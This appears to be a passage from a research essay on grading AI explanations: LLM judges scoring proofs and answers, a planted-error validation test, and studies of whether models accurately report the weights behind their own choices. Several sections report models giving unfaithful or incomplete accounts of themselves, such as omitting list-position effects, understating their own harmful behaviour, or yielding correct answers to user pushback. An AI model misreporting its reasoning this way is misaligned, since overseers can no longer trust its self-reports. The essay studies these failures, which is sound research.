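These results don't show whether a judge missed a flaw or detected it and rated it harmless. Planting the flaws gives researchers more control over them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing how many points the errors should take off the score. The 48 resulting proofs contain flaws such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification, so the study tests small defects in general, not wrong numbers in particular.

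The main measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 7, giving 7 instead of 6 counts 1/49 as much as giving 7 instead of 0. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other, but none of the judges reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without those aids, the best judge reached 0.53.

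Giving the judges the reference solutions raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse when they had the solutions. The flawed proofs were altered versions of the reference solutions, so a judge could in principle have found many of the changes by comparing the two. But the judges also had to decide how many points to deduct for each flaw, which is harder than spotting it.

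Several judges also gave grades that were far too high. In single attempts with the reference and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were 1.35 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B's 1.73 and Kimi K2.5's 2.24. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.69 points too low. Running the same model 16 times and taking the most common grade improved agreement by only about 5% on average, so most of the errors weren't random.

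A different procedure worked better for some models. Ospanov and colleagues had a model defend every possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each defence was, returning more often to the promising ones. Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa rose from 0.45 with majority voting to 0.63, and its average excess fell from 1.38 points to 0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four, hardly changed. Having to argue for a 6 may keep a judge from jumping to a 7. Writing the best case for each of the three verdicts before choosing one could help in the same way.

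### When the human labels are uncertain

Part of the disagreement between judges and people arises because people also disagree with each other. The two experts in that study gave the same mark to only 58% of the proofs, though their marks were within one point on 85%. A judge that matched one expert's marks on 58% of the proofs would agree with that expert as often as the other expert did. On the ConceptARC puzzles, too, annotators agreed on only about 85% of the written rules.

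An accuracy of 54% on four grades could reflect a mediocre judge, uncertain labels or both. To tell which, a study should have at least two people grade the same items independently, then check whether the judge agrees with each person as closely as the people agree with each other, as Chen and Wan did for physics explanations.

Uncertain labels could explain some of ProofAutoGrader's errors, but hardly why they are so lopsided. If people simply found it hard to choose between 6 and 7, a good judge should differ from them about equally in both directions. ProofAutoGrader passed 60% of the "almost" proofs as correct, but failed to recognise only 25 of the 300 correct proofs, or 8%. The experts in the 2026 olympiad study differed from each other by only 0.08 points on average, so their disagreements don't explain why a judge was one or two points too generous.

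### More labels, less agreement

Adding a middle verdict gives a judge more opportunities to disagree with people. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Qwen 2.5-72B on SciEntsBank, a set of students' science answers that comes in versions with two, three or five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge's most common mistakes were calling partially correct answers correct and correct answers partially correct. It also labelled many irrelevant answers partially correct.

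Some of this fall is unavoidable. A judge that confuses "incomplete" with "irrelevant" makes an error when there are five labels but not when there are two, because both then count as incorrect. To check whether the longer list makes the judge worse, a researcher can merge the five labels into two afterwards and compare the results with verdicts from a two-label prompt. If the merged verdicts are as accurate, the finer labels have only revealed confusion that the shorter list hid, and it makes sense to keep them because they provide more information without reducing accuracy.

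The middle label can also lose some answers while it attracts others. The 17 small open-weight models that Cong and colleagues tested tended to choose it for hard answers, but they often labelled hard answers that did belong there as "correct". A judge can therefore use the middle label about as often as people do and still put it on the wrong answers. (The difficulty estimates came from the models' own mistakes, so low accuracy on the hardest answers is partly built in.)

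Leaving doubtful cases to people helps only a little. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and kept only the verdicts on which enough runs agreed. With five labels and the strictest agreement threshold, the judge graded 54% of the answers, and it graded 64% of those correctly.

SciEntsBank has no label for a wrong number, so these results are only indirect evidence about numerical flaws. A grader who wants to know how a particular judge handles such flaws has to test that judge.

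### A validation test

The most useful test plants the errors, because the true verdicts then follow from how the test was built. It needs about 100 explanations that are known to be fully correct, preferably because someone has run them as code. Each one provides four items:

| Version | Example | True verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Start at 7 and add 3 each time | fully correct |
| Equivalent rewording | The nth term is 3n + 4 | fully correct |
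| Only a number changed | Start at 7 and add 4 each time | numerically flawed |
| Only the pattern changed | Start at 7 and multiply by 3 each time | wrong |

The last version keeps both numbers, so a judge can't succeed just by checking whether 7 and 3 appear. The versions should also be similar in length and style.

1. Mark the open numbers and set the tolerances before changing anything. Each changed number must fall outside its tolerance but stay within the allowed values.
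2. Carry the changed number through the text. "Add 4 each time, so the fifth term is 23" tests whether the judge compares the step with the reference. If the text still gave the fifth term as 19, the judge could find the error from the contradiction alone. Both kinds occur in practice, so it is worth including some of each and counting them separately.
3. Vary the errors. Some steps should be slightly wrong and others badly wrong, and the set should include wrong units, miscopied numbers and slips in arithmetic.
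4. Check every version. Some of the changes in the 2024 study turned out to be harmless, and the students moved them to the group that shouldn't lose marks. Rewordings need checking too. Replacing words with synonyms hurt Qwen 2.5-72B's grading more than any other change, but in some cases the replacement had altered the meaning of the answer.
5. Have people or a different model write the changes. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate flawed proofs and then left it out of their tests, because models can be biased when they judge their own work.
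6. Shuffle the items and show them to the judge one at a time, with the same rubric and reference as in real use.

Suppose that a judge produces these invented results:

| Version | Judge: fully correct | Judge: numerically flawed | Judge: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Equivalent rewording | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| Only a number changed | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Only the pattern changed | 3 | 5 | 92 |

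The judge almost always accepts good explanations and rarely penalises unusual wording. It also recognises 92% of the wrong patterns. But it finds only 35 of the 100 numerical flaws and usually passes the rest, so it mostly fails to detect these errors. It may need a separate question about each number, or a program that compares the numbers with the reference. If it had instead marked most of the other 65 as wrong, it would be detecting the errors but misclassifying them, and the rubric would need clearer definitions.

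The overall agreement is 319 out of 400, or 80%. In real use it would probably look even better, because most tests aren't a quarter numerical flaws. If 85% of a model's explanations are fully correct, 5% are numerically flawed and 10% are wrong, the expected agreement is

0.85 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.92 = 0.926

where 0.96 is the average of the first two rows. A judge with 93% agreement sounds reliable, and its kappa would be 0.72, about the same as that of the ConceptARC annotators. Yet it misses nearly two thirds of the numerical flaws. If it never recognised a single one, agreement would fall only to 91%.

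The judge's total count of flaws would also look reassuring. It would label 4.4% of the explanations numerically flawed, close to the true 5%, but only 40% of those would actually be numerically flawed. Most of the rest would be good explanations that the judge had marked down by mistake.

With 100 items in the row, a result of 35% means the true rate is plausibly between 26% and 45%. With only 20 items, the range would be about 18% to 57%, too wide to distinguish a poor judge from a fair one.

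Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make themselves. A judge from the same family as the tested model could also share its misconceptions, and planted errors wouldn't reveal that. It therefore helps to have two people grade a sample of real explanations too, with extra ones that the judge passed, since most of the missed flaws would be there. If the rubric changes as a result, the next test needs new explanations, because wording tuned to one set of mistakes may not work as well on others.

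## Grading a model's account of its own decisions

When a model explains its own decisions, the grader has to work out the correct rule from the model's behavior, because it isn't known in advance as it is for a number series or a word problem. To check a stated income threshold, for example, a lender can submit applications that differ only in income and see where the refusals start. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gets some of its reference answers in a similar way, by deleting part of a question, such as a hint, and recording whether the model's answer changes.

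### Measuring the weights behind a choice

Many decisions involve several considerations, so the reference is a set of weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report such weights. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two items of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth. Each character has five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as floor area or ceiling height. The character multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and picks the option with the higher total.

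1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in this training data.
2. Each model made 50 new choices for every character. A *logistic regression*, which estimates how strongly each attribute affects the odds of choosing an option, gave the weights that the model was actually using.
3. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character.

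The regression in step 2 has the form

log odds of choosing A = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ (plus a constant)

where d₁ is the difference between options A and B on the first attribute, as a share of that attribute's range, and w₁ is its weight. The fitted weights correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random ones, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly. The fitted weights are therefore the better reference, because an accurate report describes what the model does, even where that differs from what it was meant to learn.

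The grade was the correlation between reported and fitted weights, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none:

| Reports graded | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
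| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights that the fine-tuned models used. The near-zero correlations show that common sense about condos doesn't help to guess random weights. For the third row, the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters and tested on the other half. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights.

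The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. These rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge because common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) illustrate the problem in *Strangers to Themselves*, where twelve models predicted their own behaviour on nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. When they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28.

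### Errors in the reference

A reference estimated from choices contains errors. One check is to fit the weights separately to two halves of the data and compare them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) did this for models that compare pairs of answers and found reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986. At 0.911, even a perfect report should correlate with the fitted weights at only about 0.95, the square root of the reliability.

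The fitted rule may also describe the decisions badly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression predicted 80.4% of the choices, but its most influential attribute was the one the model named in only 61.0% of cases.

Some of that gap probably comes from errors in the reference. Freedman and Toni used the attribute that most favoured the option their regression predicted. In the 19.6% of cases where the regression predicted the wrong option, that attribute supports the option the model rejected, so a mismatch is almost certain. If none of those cases matched, agreement in the others would be about 76%. A grader should therefore check how well the fitted rule predicts new choices before attributing a mismatch to the explanation.

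### What correlation hides

Suppose a model's true weights for three attributes of a condo are 80 for ceiling height, −40 for distance from the centre and 20 for floor area. A report of 40, −20 and 10 correlates perfectly with them, although every number is half the true one.

This may not be an error at all. Say that condo A beats condo B on ceiling height by 0.2 of the range, is farther from the centre by 0.5 and has less floor area by 0.1. The true weights give A a lead of

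80 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.1 = −6

so the model prefers B. The halved weights give −3, and the model still prefers B. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the lead by that number, which can't change its sign. The manual for a statistics program that analyses choices, SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, makes the same point: the option with the largest utility stays the largest however one scales the utilities.

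The size of the fitted weights carries some information, because larger weights in a logistic regression mean more consistent choices. But the models were asked for weights from −100 to 100 without being told what level of consistency 100 represented, so halving all the weights in an answer would not be an error.

Correlation also ignores a constant added to every weight, even though the constant can change which condo the weights favour. Here are five reports graded against the true weights of 80, −40 and 20. The fourth column gives the share of random pairs of condos for which the reported and true weights favour the same one, assuming the differences on the three attributes are independent and follow the same normal distribution.

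| Report | What is different | Correlation | Same condo preferred | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, −20, 10 | every weight halved | 1 | 100% | fully correct |
| 80, −60, 20 | second weight too large | 0.997 | 94% | numerically flawed |
| 80, −40, 60 | third attribute outranks second | 0.93 | 88% | numerically flawed |
| 80, −40, −20 | third sign flipped | 0.93 | 86% | wrong |
| 50, −70, −10 | every weight 30 too low | 1 | 81% | wrong |

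The last report has a perfect correlation, but it gets the direction of an effect wrong and predicts the fewest choices. The third and fourth reports have the same correlation because each misses the third weight by 40, in opposite directions. The fourth is wrong because it flips a sign, which would also make a formula wrong.

An explanation that gives the wrong order of importance is harder to grade. In the third report, all the directions are right and changing one number fixes the error, so "numerically flawed" fits. But if the question was "what matters most to the model?", the answer depends only on the order. An explanation that names floor area instead of ceiling height is then wrong, and it has no number to correct.

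To assign these verdicts, a grader can put both sets of weights on the same scale, for example by making the largest weight 100 in size, then compare the signs and then the sizes. The grader should leave a sign ungraded if there are too few data to tell whether the fitted weight is positive or negative. Rescaling can make one mistake look like several. If the fitted weights are 80, −40 and 20 and the model reports 40, −40 and 20, only the first is wrong, but after rescaling, the other two are twice as large as they should be. The verdict is still "numerically flawed", but the count of wrong numbers isn't reliable.

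### From a correlation to verdicts

The published correlations don't show how many explanations would get each verdict, but a rough calculation suggests that the results are less impressive than a correlation of 0.74 might seem. If reported and fitted weights followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean about 32% of the signs were wrong, and 0.74 would mean about 23%. If the mistakes were also independent, all five signs would be right in about 15% of the explanations at 0.54 and 26% at 0.74. The random weights were uniform rather than normal, and many of the flipped signs would belong to weights near zero, which hardly affect the choices. Still, a strict grader would probably call most of these explanations wrong, even after the training.

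Correlation works better for summarizing many reports than for grading one. With only five weights, roughly one random report in five would correlate at 0.5 or more. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this by pooling the 500 weights of all the characters, but the pooled correlation can fall even when the reports imply the right choices. This would happen, for example, if a model halved all of Macbeth's weights and doubled all of another character's.

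When the numbers in an explanation have a fixed unit, it is an error for them all to be off by the same factor. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. Being first in the list was worth about $12 a night, so an explanation that put it at $6 would be numerically flawed. Percentages also have a fixed scale, so Blandfort and Pawar report the average error and its direction along with the correlation. When the models in their study predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, they understated harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average, which a correlation would not show.

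The hotel study also graded explanations that contained no weights. The order of importance implied by the stated reasons had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.85 with the measured order, depending on the model. The models' choices depended on list position and the number of reviews, but their explanations left these out and cited the hotel's brand too often. An explanation that names only rating and price is incomplete if it leaves room for other influences, and wrong if it claims that nothing else mattered.

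Recent models still leave out such influences. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models could tell when a user's suggestion had affected their answer. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on suggestions that did and didn't have an effect, was between 0.50 and 0.66. Guessing would give 0.50. Training raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86.

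### Stored facts or monitoring

Researchers disagree about what an accurate report shows. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the weights study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The models couldn't have guessed random weights, and they couldn't have inferred them from their own choices, because the choices and the reports were in separate conversations. But fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have both made the model choose condos with low ceilings and stored the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model could then report the stored fact without monitoring the decision.

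Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility but say they didn't test whether the models introspect. Singh and colleagues don't test it either, since their experiments examine other kinds of self-report. Morris and Plunkett, two of the researchers behind the weights study, later named the problem *causal bypassing*. In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (2025), they argue that it matters because training can't store a fact for every new situation, whereas a report that depends on the actual process could stay accurate in new situations.

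The direct test is to change the internal process and see whether the report changes with it. This is difficult for a preference between condos but possible for a single number inside a model. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned models to report such numbers, including the activation of one artificial neuron. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers replaced the activation with another value, the reports often did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. Training on replaced values corrected most of these failures. So, at least in this simple setting, a report can be accurate without depending on the thing it describes.

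### Good decisions with bad reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first part of the weights study with open models from the Qwen3 family. *Decision performance* was the correlation between the fitted weights and the intended ones, and *faithfulness* was the correlation between the fitted weights and the reported ones. Partway through training, the 32-billion-parameter model had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only 0.25. Later in the same run, its decision performance was 0.92 and its faithfulness was 0.83, although it had never trained on reports.

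Smaller models learned to choose about equally well, but their reports never became accurate. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to point the wrong way. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation for this. In 15 runs with Google's Gemma-4 models, faithful reports again appeared only in the larger model, but without the delay. The gap may also depend on how the grader asks. When the researchers let the large Qwen3 model reason before replying, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, but they tried this in only one run.

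They also looked for signs that the choices and the reports came from the same source. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated which of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting, and compared the two. The similarity averaged 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. This is some evidence against pure bypassing, but it doesn't establish monitoring in the sense that Singh and colleagues require. The two groups also overlap, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's choices and reports share a source. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports that don't depend on the process they describe.

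A grader can give a verdict without knowing whether the explanation came from a stored fact or from monitoring. If the signs and relative sizes of the reported weights match those of the fitted weights, the explanation is fully correct as a description of the choices tested. The match doesn't show that the stated rule produced the decisions, as was also true of the ConceptARC rules that matched the models' grids.

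The grader needs to measure the reference again after any further training. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the new self-descriptions partly matched the old behaviour.
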